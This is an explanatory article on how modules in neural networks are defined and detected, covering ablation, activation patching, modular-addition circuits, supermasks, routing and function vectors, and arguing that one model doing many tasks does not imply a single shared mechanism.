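# Modules inside large neural networks: how they can be detected, and why one model doing many tasks does not show one mechanism

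## What a module is, and what the claim about shared mechanisms says

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. A training procedure adjusts them a little at a time until the program does well on many examples. One such network can translate French, add numbers and write code, and researchers who want to know how it does this often ask whether it contains modules. A module is a part of the network that does one job and that someone could change or remove with little effect on the other jobs. Psychologists and neuroscientists asked the same question about the brain decades earlier, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

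A mechanism is the series of steps by which a network turns an input into an output, together with the parts that carry them out. Some pairs of tasks may well share a mechanism, but one model doing both doesn't show that they do. An engineer could put a translation network and an adding network side by side, add a switch that sends each input to the right one, and save everything as a single file. That file would be one model that does both tasks, but the tasks would share only the switch. Large networks are trained, not assembled this way, so the example doesn't show what they are like inside.

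### Neurons, weights and the parts of a transformer

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b, which then stay fixed. The activation is the neuron's output for a given input, so it varies with the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

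Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a long list of numbers, or vector. This vector, called the residual stream, passes through the model's layers, and each layer adds something to it. Attention heads add information from other positions. For example, at the end of "The Colosseum is in", a head can copy information from the position of "Colosseum". MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time and contain neurons of the kind just described. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next.

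A dense network uses every weight to process every input, but its outputs for two different inputs can still depend on different neurons. This is because a ReLU neuron outputs zero when its summed input is negative, so it contributes nothing to later layers for that input.

A neuron or region is selective for a task if it responds more to that task's inputs than to others. Selectivity is only a correlation, since a neuron can respond to French text without the model's translation depending on that neuron. To test for dependence, researchers ablate part of the network, which means they switch off or replace its activity, and see what changes. A double dissociation occurs when ablating one part impairs task A but not task B, and ablating another part impairs B but not A. Neuropsychologists see the same pattern in patients with brain injuries, and they still disagree about how much it proves.

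### Four meanings of "one"

Calling a network "one" system can mean that it has one set of weights, that one training procedure produced it, that the same active parts perform every task, or that it follows one algorithm throughout. Almost any model has a single set of weights and a single training procedure. The claim about shared mechanisms requires the same active parts or the same algorithm, and a single set of weights does not guarantee either.

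Language models provide direct evidence about parts. A circuit is a small part of a model that nearly reproduces the model's behaviour on one task when the rest is disabled. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for ten language tasks of two broad kinds and found small but non-zero overlap between the circuits for one kind and those for the other.

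The case of algorithms is more contested, and the main test bed is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. The networks usually placed each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59. From there Zhong and colleagues described two ways to the answer. In the "Clock" algorithm the network adds the two angles, and the score for a candidate answer c is

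cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct sum. In the "Pizza" algorithm the network takes the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint still carries information about a + b, but it moves towards the centre of the circle as a and b move apart, so the score picks up an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

If a and b lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which carries no information about the answer. Only Pizza scores should therefore depend on a − b, which can be tested. In a network with constant attention, the scores did depend on a − b, and the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of their variance on each of three circles, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. A network with ordinary trainable attention, trained on the same data, showed no such dependence.

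Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined these results and disagreed. They downloaded two of the original trained networks, grouped all neurons tuned to the same frequency w, and studied each group as a whole. In both the supposed Clock network and the supposed Pizza network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group's first-layer inputs, and the points formed the flat disc characteristic of Pizza. They concluded that both designs implement the same algorithm. They also drew on *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which describes an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem as a still more general procedure behind a wider range of networks.

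Whether two networks run "one algorithm" depends partly on how coarse a description one accepts. Whichever description one accepts, the constant-attention network relied on several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. The network was running several copies of the same calculation in parallel, each at a different frequency. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues likewise find a separate group of neurons for each frequency, so one algorithm can have several sets of parts even within one network doing one task.

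Even complete access to a network may not single out one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation, and they found many different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit allowed several readings of what its neurons computed. They also started from two candidate algorithms and tested whether changing a variable in the algorithm had the same effect as changing the matching neurons. Both passed with perfect scores, in more than one place in the network. It is hard to know how far this carries over to large models, where nobody can list all the candidates.

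Mechanisms are harder to identify from a network's inputs and outputs alone. The philosopher Fodor (1983) noted in *The Modularity of Mind* that two machines can have identical inputs and outputs even if one adds integers in a single primitive operation, perhaps by measuring a voltage, and the other adds them in a series of smaller steps.

### Rival definitions of a module

Fodor's own notion of a module is demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine features, including speed, automatic operation and innateness. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that while the system works, it can use only its input and whatever it stores itself. The standard evidence for this is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them,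 so what they learned by measuring apparently never reaches the system that judges length. There is also some evidence against encapsulation, where outside information does get in. For example, people who see one flash while hearing two beeps report two flashes. Other cases are less clear. A film of someone saying "ga" with the sound "ba" dubbed over it makes people hear "da", but a defender of modules can reply that speech perception is a single module that takes in both sound and sight.

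Fodor also requires domain specificity, meaning that a module handles a narrow range of inputs. A brain region that responded only to faces would be evidence of such a module. The fusiform face area looked like such a region until imaging studies found that cars and birds activate it too. Later writers loosened the definition considerably. Barrett and Kurzban, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the extreme case, require only that a mechanism have a specialised function. It is hard to say what would count as evidence against a module in that sense.

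*Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, by the psychologist Sternberg (2001), gives a definition that is more useful for work on artificial networks. Two parts of a process are modules if each can be changed without changing the other. When someone watches for a faint light, for example, one part of the process registers the light and another decides whether to say "yes". A brighter light should improve the registering without changing the decision rule, and a bigger reward for correct detections should change the decision rule without affecting the registering. Sternberg asks for all four results, the two effects and the two absences of effect. An absence alone is weak evidence, because the measure may be too crude to detect a change or the manipulation too weak to cause one. The two effects help to rule out both possibilities.

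If every manipulation changes both measures, that is weak evidence against separate modules, because a better-chosen manipulation might still change only one. Noise biases the test toward finding separate modules, because imprecise data will show "no effect" whether or not there is one.

Sternberg distinguishes this method, which divides the process behind one task into parts, from the comparison of different tasks, where double dissociations belong. Using a double dissociation to identify the parts of each process usually requires a theory of how each task works, and the result does little to confirm that theory. This warning applies to the claim that A and B share a mechanism, because that claim is about two tasks. A double dissociation is evidence that the two processes differ somewhere, but it doesn't show which steps differ or how many they share.

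Engineers and neuroscientists also use "modularity" to describe wiring. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) distinguish structural modularity, which means dense connections within groups of neurons and sparse ones between them, from functional modularity, which means different parts do different jobs. Clustered connections are evidence of structural modularity, but functional modularity needs other evidence, such as a group that carries information about only one input, or whose ablation harms only one job.

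Béna and Goodman tested whether the first kind brings the second. They built networks from two groups of 25 neurons, gave each group its own picture of a handwritten digit, and set a task that required the groups to exchange roughly one bit of information. With a fraction p of the possible connections between the groups in place, the usual index of structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p),

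which runs from 0 for full connection to 0.5 for none. Even above Q = 0.4, where fewer than about one in nine of those connections exist, the groups specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum. This is a toy network, but it is enough to show that clustered wiring doesn't guarantee a division of labour.

The definition of a module at the start of this section combines functional modularity with Sternberg's separate modifiability and drops the rest of Fodor's list. Encapsulation in particular would be an odd requirement for a transformer, because each layer takes its input from a residual stream that all the earlier layers have written to.

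### Modularity as a matter of degree

Fodor said that by "modular" he always meant modular "to some interesting extent", and later researchers also treat modularity as a matter of degree. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) says a system shows some functional specialisation when one function consistently recruits only some of its parts, and calls the system modular when that specialisation is very pronounced, but nobody has fixed how pronounced it must be. The phrase "little effect on the other jobs" also depends on an unstated threshold, which two researchers with the same data can set differently.

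Whether a group of neurons counts as a module or a shared mechanism also depends on which tasks one compares. If a group handles all arithmetic in a language model, it is a module when arithmetic is compared with translation, but a shared mechanism when addition is compared with subtraction. The choice of units matters as much. Two tasks can use the same MLP block but different neurons within it, so they overlap completely if one counts blocks and not at all if one counts neurons. The units can also be directions in the joint activity of many neurons, since a network can keep two tasks separate by using different directions.

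### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

A part is necessary for a task if the model fails without it, and sufficient if it is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablation tests for necessity. In its simplest form, the experimenter overwrites some activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why this method is imprecise. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations also carry the information that the text is English and that it states a fact. Ablation can make the model answer wrongly by disturbing any of this information.

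Activation patching is more precise. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and copies chosen activations from one run into the other. The clean prompt is the one that produces the behaviour of interest, and the other is the corrupted prompt. If copying corrupted activations into the clean run breaks the behaviour, the patched parts are necessary for it. If copying clean activations into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, the patched parts are sufficient for it.

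Corrupting parts and restoring them can give different answers about which parts matter. Suppose a part C produces the output and takes its input from A and B. If C needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If C needs only one of them, restoring either is enough, and corrupting either does no harm because the other still provides the input. An experimenter who used only ablation would then conclude that neither A nor B matters. Something close to this second case occurs in real transformers, where some attention heads have little effect until an experimenter disables another head, and then perform its function. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

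Patching a late neuron may restore the whole behaviour even though the neuron could not do the task alone, because its clean activation already contains the results of every earlier part that feeds it. The neuron is sufficient only given those results. For reasons like these, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the evidence for a circuit as strong only when several interventions give consistent results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

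Translation and arithmetic may both fail when an experimenter ablates a part that only detects that the prompt is in English. That part is necessary for both tasks, but it isn't a shared mechanism for translating and adding. Conversely, ablating a part that the model uses for both tasks may harm only one of them if the model has a backup for the other.

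## Theory: one network can hold separate mechanisms

### Two networks with the same answers

Two very small networks show how one model can use either separate parts or the same parts for different tasks. Both take two numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂, and a cue c that sets the task. When c = 0 the correct output is the sum, x₁ + x₂, and when c = 1 it is the absolute difference, |x₁ − x₂|. The weights are simple enough to write by hand, so the networks need no training.

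Network S keeps the tasks separate. It has three neurons, and its output y adds them up:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2c)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − (1 − c))

h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − (1 − c))

y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

The cue switches neurons off by lowering their total input to zero or below. In the addition task, h₂ and h₃ each subtract 1 from a difference that can't exceed 1, so they output zero and only h₁ can contribute. In the difference task, h₁ subtracts 2 from a sum that can't exceed 2, so it outputs zero. Then h₂ gives the answer if x₁ is larger, and h₃ gives it if x₂ is larger.

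Network T shares most of its parts. It first sorts the two numbers, and then adds the smaller to the larger or subtracts it:

r = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

max = x₂ + r

min = x₁ − r

y = max + ReLU(min − c) − ReLU(min − (1 − c))

If x₁ is larger, r is the gap between the numbers, so adding r to x₂ gives x₁ and subtracting r from x₁ gives x₂. If x₂ is larger, r is zero and the numbers are already in the right places. The cue matters only in the last line. For the inputs 0.7 and 0.2, the two networks compute these values:

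| Network and part | Add (c = 0) | Difference (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| S: h₁ | 0.9 | 0 |
| S: h₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| S: h₃ | 0 | 0 |
| S: output | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T: r | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T: max | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| T: min | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| T: ReLU(min − c) | 0.2 | 0 |
| T: ReLU(min − (1 − c)) | 0 | 0.2 |
| T: output | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The outputs also agree for every other pair of numbers, because the larger number plus the smaller is always the sum and the larger minus the smaller is always the absolute difference. No test using only the permitted inputs can distinguish S from T. A cue of 0.5 would distinguish them, because S would then output 0 for this pair and T would output 0.7. But that difference depends on a detail of the wiring, and rounding the cue to 0 or 1 before it reached either network would hide it again.

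Ablation shows a difference between S and T, but not a clean one. In S, switching off h₁ ruins addition and leaves the difference task intact, while switching off h₂ and h₃ does the reverse. In T, setting max or min to zero ruins both tasks, but setting r to zero ruins only the difference task, because r is added in max and subtracted in min and so cancels when the two are summed. T also shows a double dissociation: switching off the first neuron in its last line harms only addition, and switching off the second harms only the difference task. This fits Sternberg's warning, because the two processes differ only in the last step.

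The two tasks in S have no active neuron in common, so we can't infer that a model uses one mechanism just because it is one model. T shows that we can't infer two separate mechanisms from two different tasks either. One counterexample is enough to make an inference invalid, however small the network. But nobody trained S or T, so they are not evidence about which arrangement training tends to produce.

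Networks produced by search or training can also differ greatly inside while giving identical outputs. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same layout of neurons but random starting weights, then used stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to train it to copy the picture.

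In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early neurons and later ones build on it, so largely the same computation produces both halves of the skull. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the output layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could alter the height of the mouth without distorting the rest of the skull, while changing weights in the copy distorted the whole picture.

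The trained copy does not resemble S either. Kumar and colleagues call its organisation fractured, because several redundant pieces do what one could do, and entangled, because the pieces disturb each other. Such pieces might count as separate mechanisms, but they wouldn't be modules, because changing one would affect the others. The comparison covers only three pictures, and the idea that large models are organised this way is a hypothesis.

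### How many subnetworks fit in one network

Three neurons can hold two tasks, but that does not show how much room a larger network has. Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis gave one early indication. It holds that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that could match the full network's accuracy if trained on their own. Later work found subnetworks that perform well without any training of their weights. A "supermask" selects such a subnetwork by keeping some of the random connections and deleting the rest.

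Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, used this to put thousands of tasks into one network. They gave every weight in a layer the same size and a random sign, and never changed the weights again. For each task i they learned a mask Mᵢ, a list of ones and zeros with one entry per weight. The network's output for an input x is then

p = f(x, W ⊙ Mᵢ),

where W is the fixed set of weights and ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by its own entry in the mask. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible masks, so even a small one offers an enormous choice.

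Gradient descent can't adjust a one or a zero by a small amount, so it learns the mask indirectly, by adjusting a continuous score for each connection. When the network processes an example, it uses only the connections whose scores are above a cut-off. When the training procedure calculates which scores to raise or lower to reduce the error, it ignores the cut-off and treats the scores as if they were the mask itself. After many examples, the connections that help with the task have high scores. For their largest experiment, Wortsman and colleagues kept every connection whose score was above zero.

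The network also needs the right mask for each input. If someone names the task, this is a matter of looking it up. If nobody does, the method relies on the fact that a network is usually more confident on the kind of data it learned from. A standard measure of confidence is the entropy of the output probabilities,

H(p) = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ,

which is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when every answer is equally likely. Wortsman and colleagues first blend all k masks, giving each a share αᵢ = 1/k, and run the input through the blended network. Then they calculate how the entropy would change if each share grew slightly, and choose the mask for which

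−∂H/∂αᵢ

is largest, because more of that mask would make the output confident fastest. A single calculation covers all the masks, so there is no need to try them one at a time.

In the largest experiment, every task was to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels of every image shuffled in a fixed way that differed between tasks. The network had hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. It learned 2,500 of these tasks one after another, and then had to infer the task from a single image. Its average accuracy was 93.45%, compared with 94.71% for a separate network trained on each task. A wrongly inferred task counted as a wrong answer, so accuracy this high means the method chose the right mask nearly every time. In a harder version, the network got no signal when one task ended and the next began, and accuracy was still 92.54%.

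These subnetworks can't all be disjoint. If they were, the network's roughly 315,000 weights would leave about 126 for each task, fewer than the 784 pixels in each image. The masks must therefore reuse many of the same connections in different combinations. Since the weights are random, two tasks can depend on the same ones without sharing anything learned in training.

The result also depends heavily on storage outside the network. At one bit per weight, the 2,500 masks take up nearly 800 million bits, and they contain everything the system learned. An ordinary language model has no such masks, so its own weights and the input must determine which parts are active. The experiment therefore shows that one fixed network contains a very large number of usable subnetworks, but not that a network could store the instructions for choosing among all of them. Wortsman and colleagues partly addressed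 this by storing masks in a second network of fixed size, and the system reached 97.43% on five simple digit tasks.

Choosing the mask was easy partly because the shuffled tasks were all equally hard. For 36 tasks that differed only by rotations of 10 degrees, the experimenters used 128 images at a time and a slower search. They also report that the method fails when a mask gives confident answers on data from the wrong task. Masks also worked on photographs when the experimenters specified the task. Across 100 ten-way classification tasks, the masks reached 89.58% accuracy, compared with 92.55% for separate models that took up about fifty times as much storage.

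### Pressures towards separation

Whether training uses this room depends on what it rewards. The usual argument for separate mechanisms starts from interference. Suppose a training step on task A changes the weights slightly, with a step size η. Its effect on task B is approximately

change in B's error ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B).

Here ∇L_A lists how much A's error would rise if each weight increased, and ∇L_B does the same for B. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the tasks depend on different weights, every product is zero and a training step on A doesn't affect B. If they need opposite changes to the same weights, the sum is negative, and a step that helps A harms B. When the sum is positive, a step that helps one task also helps the other, so separate weights prevent this benefit as well as the harm.

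Interference is easiest to see when a network learns tasks one after another, because training on a new task can overwrite what earlier tasks need, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Wortsman and colleagues measured it on the shuffled digits with a network whose tasks shared every layer except the last. Average accuracy was 71.67% after 10 tasks and 20.88% after 250, where guessing would give 10%. With a separate mask for each task, average accuracy stayed above 93%. This is an extreme case, since the tasks arrive in sequence and each shuffles the input differently. When training mixes tasks, as language-model training usually does, the updates for one task can keep correcting the damage from another.

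*Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) describes earlier findings that modular organisation tends to emerge, and to make a difference, when a network's inputs or internal activity vary along only a few dimensions. This makes sense geometrically, because two randomly chosen directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so two tasks can use the same neurons with little interference.

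Biologists have a different argument, based on changing goals. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small networks to look at a grid four pixels wide and two high, which could contain one kind of pattern on the left and another on the right. When the goal was always to detect "left and right", the evolved networks had no clear modules. When the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined them, so only the final part had to change at each switch. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, call such goals modularly varying. The important condition is that each new goal shares its sub-problems with the earlier ones.

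This result may be fragile. A group at the 2022 AI Safety Camp tried to reproduce the neural-network experiment and reported in *Introduction* that the replication had "mostly failed". Their networks did not become modular under either fixed or alternating goals, across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. The replication wasn't exact, because they used a simpler way of choosing which networks reproduced. They also didn't attempt Kashtan and Alon's second experiment, which used logic circuits. They suggest that switching repeatedly between the same two goals may favour non-modular networks that happen to be good at that particular switch, but they couldn't rule out that their search was unable to find the modular solutions.

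The evidence that penalizing connections produces modules is stronger. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) used the same kind of grid task and evolved networks under pressure to keep their connections few or short. The networks became modular even with a fixed goal, and more so when the goals varied. They also adapted faster when the goal changed. Modularity was lower on a problem that needs information from the whole grid at once, so the penalty's effect depends on the task. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found that raising the penalty in networks trained by trial and error to navigate produced separate modules for the two directions of movement, but performance collapsed past a certain point.

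Ordinary training can include a similar pressure. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers on five calculations: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They added a penalty on the total size of the weights, which drives unneeded weights to zero, and scored how far each weight's influence was concentrated on a single calculation. At the end of training, the median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a strong penalty. The first layer stayed only weakly specialised under the strong penalty. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks them without removing them, had much less effect.

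The trained networks in that experiment resemble T, which shares its early steps and separates the tasks at the end. But part of the separation comes from the design. Each network computed all five answers at once and output them through separate sets of neurons, so the calculations had to separate somewhere before the end.

Brains use energy to maintain their connections and activity, and that could be why they are modular. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that artificial networks don't have this metabolic constraint, so finding modules in them would suggest that learning the tasks can be enough to produce them. It cites recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in as input. After training on many tasks, some of these networks had groups of neurons that were each active in only one task.

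### Pressures towards sharing

Shared parts can learn faster. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) analyses networks that are linear except for switches that turn pathways on and off. In simplified form, a weight b in such a network changes at the rate

τ db/dt = Σₚ (other weights on pathway p) × (error left at the end of p),

where the sum runs over all the active pathways that pass through b, and τ sets the overall speed. A weight that serves three tasks collects a learning signal from all three. If those signals agree, the shared pathway grows faster than pathways that serve one task each, and it removes most of the error before they have developed. The pathways are in effect racing, and the most widely shared one tends to win.

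*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extended this analysis to ReLU networks, which have no built-in switches. The network received an item and one of three contexts, and had to list the item's properties. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one. Training produced no neurons specific to one context, even though separate neurons for each context would be an obvious solution and the network had more than enough neurons for it. The network behaved like four pathways, with one active in every context and the other three each active in two of the three contexts.

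Jarvis and colleagues also built a version with one pathway per context, and it learned more slowly. They proved that, for their one-layer network and this dataset, the arrangement they had found was the fastest possible. With four and five contexts, each context pathway was active in all contexts but one, so sharing increased as they added contexts. The pathways also produced wrong answers for some contexts, and other pathways cancelled those answers. If one pathway were removed, the resulting errors would therefore be weak evidence of what that pathway does on its own.

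This seems to conflict with the results from the recurrent networks that had groups of neurons for single tasks. One possible reason is that the contexts in this experiment all involved the same items and shared some answers, so there was a lot to reuse. Jarvis and colleagues also used no weight penalty, and specialisation in Shi and colleagues' experiment was similarly weak until they added one.

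Sharing also helps a network with cases it hasn't trained on. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, networks that started with small weights went through the race and so could handle untrained combinations of inputs and outputs. Networks that started with large weights did just as well on the trained combinations, but they didn't develop a shared representation and failed on new ones. Even supermasks benefit from what earlier tasks have in common. When Wortsman and colleagues started each new mask from the average of the previous ones, accuracy on 20 photograph-sorting tasks rose from 89.57% to 91.66%, about the same as with a separate network per task, and a new task needed about half as much training.

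Limited capacity is another reason for tasks to share parts of their solutions. Wortsman and colleagues compared their method with parameter superposition, which stores many models in a single set of weights and gives each task a key for recovering its own. On the shuffled digits, superposition's accuracy fell from 94.80% with 10 tasks to 36.74% with 250. In a larger network it fell less, from 97.16% to 61.11%. Supermasks avoid this decline by storing a new mask for each task, so their storage grows with the number of tasks. A model of fixed size can't add storage this way, and solutions that share parts use less of its capacity.

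Sharing representations makes tasks hard to do at the same time. Network T, for example, couldn't add one pair of numbers while subtracting another, because both jobs need the same sorting step. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) describes this as a basic trade-off in neural networks, in which shared representations speed up learning and improve generalisation, while separate ones allow several tasks to run in parallel. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deep image-processing networks. The experimenters could control whether the tasks shared representations by training the network to do them one at a time or simultaneously.

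Some overlap between tasks arises without either pressure, before training begins. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) followed a language model with 410 million weights through the very start of its training. For each of 14 tasks, they listed the 1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Two of the tasks tested whether words like "this" and "these" agree with the noun that follows, one with regular nouns and the other with irregular ones. Before the first training step, when the weights were still random, the two lists already shared 15.3% of their neurons, compared with 1% expected by chance and about 3% for either task paired with a version that put an adjective before the noun. By around step 80, training had raised the overlap above 50%, but the initial pattern came from the prompts and the architecture. Measurements of overlap in a trained model therefore need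 the untrained model's figure for comparison.

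## How inputs reach the right subnetwork, and what models with a built-in router show

Unless a network has an outside store of masks, like the one Wortsman and colleagues used, it has to route inputs with its own weights and activations. Dense networks can do this without a built-in router. Mixture-of-experts models have a router that chooses among separate blocks, so they are a good place to check whether separate blocks become modules.

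### Cues that switch neurons off

The hand-written network S uses the simplest kind of routing: a cue switches a neuron off by pushing its total input below the ReLU threshold. The cue always works only if it outweighs every possible input from the image. If the cue for task 2 subtracts 0.8, for example, an image that contributes more than 0.8 still activates the neuron. While the neuron is off, gradient descent doesn't change its weights, so examples of task 2 can't overwrite what it does for task 1.

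Training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with one hidden layer, trained on images of a blob that could appear at any point of a five-by-five grid. One task depended on the blob's horizontal position and the other on its vertical position, and two extra inputs indicated the current task. When training mixed the tasks, the network reached 100% accuracy on both, and 20% of its hidden neurons responded to the relevant position in one task but not in the other. The weights from the two task inputs became negatively correlated, so if one task's input raised a neuron's total input, the other task's input tended to lower it. Flesch and colleagues say this gave the tasks independent hidden neurons, although 80% of the neurons didn't meet their criterion.

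The architecture and the pair of tasks did not by themselves determine whether this network would route. The order of training also mattered a great deal. When the same network learned one task and then the other, no task-selective neurons appeared, and it ended up applying the second task's rule to both. The task cue never changes during a long block of one task, so the network can reduce its error without using the cue. The experimenters then added a learning step that strengthened the connections between the task inputs and the hidden neurons that carried relevant information. With that step, the network developed the switching and learned the two tasks in sequence without forgetting.

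Recurrent networks can use the same principle. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) describes a network that responds to stimulus A in one context and to stimulus B in another. Each context has its own input, which shifts the neurons relative to their thresholds and so switches off the association that doesn't apply. This is evidence that the method works, but because the connections were designed mathematically, it doesn't show that training would find the method.

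Threshold switching is limited because the same weights determine both when a neuron is active and what it computes. Jarvis and colleagues proved that, on their dataset of items and contexts, neurons in a one-layer ReLU network must switch according to the context alone, not particular combinations of item and context.

Language models usually get no separate task cue, but an input can still activate only some of their neurons. *MoEfication* (2021) found that a single input activates only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks. It then split each block into groups of neurons and added small routers that picked the groups containing most of the active ones, to approximate the original output. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, likewise found that such groups approximate the MLP layers of dense language models well. The approximation worked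 for the activations that occur in real models but not for random Gaussian data, so it depends on structure in the layers' inputs. Both results suggest that dense models do something like routing. They don't show that the groups correspond to tasks, since two sentences to be translated might activate quite different groups.

### Attention as a selector of information

Attention determines which information reaches a given position in the text. At the current position, an attention head computes a query q. At that position and each earlier one, it computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then combines the values in proportion to how well their keys match the query:

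aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here d is the number of entries in the query q. The weights that produce q, k and v are fixed after training, but the shares aᵢ depend on the text, so one head can fetch information from different places on different inputs. For this reason, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads as routers that bring in information for the MLP blocks to process.

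Heads can also redirect one another, because later heads read what earlier heads have added to the residual stream. If an earlier head's output enters a later head's query, it changes where the later head attends. If it enters the keys, it changes which positions match. If it enters the values, it changes what the later head copies. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) used this scheme to plan targeted ablations and find the pathways a two-layer model relied on. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

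Information can only move from earlier layers to later ones. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out, a head can't use a result that another position computes only in a later layer, so it may have to compute the same result itself. A model could therefore contain two copies of one calculation simply because it needs the result at two depths.

In trained language models, attention supports at least two separate routes for copying. Induction heads find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and copy what came next. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token heads, which copy single tokens, from concept heads, which copy whole words as units of meaning. Token heads are vital for repeating nonsense strings, and concept heads for translating words. Ablating the token heads made models paraphrase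 text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. This suggests that the concept route had been running all along. Both routes therefore contribute, and the input affects which one dominates the output.

Attention can also prepare the ground for a division of labour among neurons. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, considered sentences made from a template and a table of facts, such as "Paris is in France" and "English is spoken widely in Canada". They proved that a dense transformer with one layer and two heads can produce all such sentences with as small an error as one likes. The output of one head depends only on the template, and the output of the other only on the subject. For each task k there is then a set of at most

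L·|T(k)| + N

For each task, a subset of the MLP neurons gives the full model's answers when all the other MLP neurons are off. L is the maximum length of a template, |T(k)| is the number of templates the task uses, and N is a limit on the number of facts in a task. The attention heads serve every task, so even this model, which was designed to be tidy, is only partly divided. Like networks S and T, it was constructed rather than trained.

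### Directions that encode the current task

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", it answers "dirty". Its weights don't change, so its activations must carry the information that the task is to give opposites. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) found that a single vector often carries this information. The model in effect compresses the examples into a vector θ, then answers a new word x using only x and θ.

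Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this information to a small number of attention heads. Researchers usually find these heads with a form of activation patching. They average each head's output over many normal prompts for a task, then copy that average into prompts with mismatched examples, such as "house" paired with "cold" and "eagle" with "small". A head's effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

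The sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest effects is the function vector v. Adding it to the residual stream in a middle layer,

r ← r + αv,

where α sets the strength, makes the model perform the task even on prompts with no examples and in ordinary prose. The vector isn't just a list of permitted answers, because Todd and colleagues found that information about the possible outputs was not enough to rebuild it. To some extent they could also add two vectors to trigger a more complex task.

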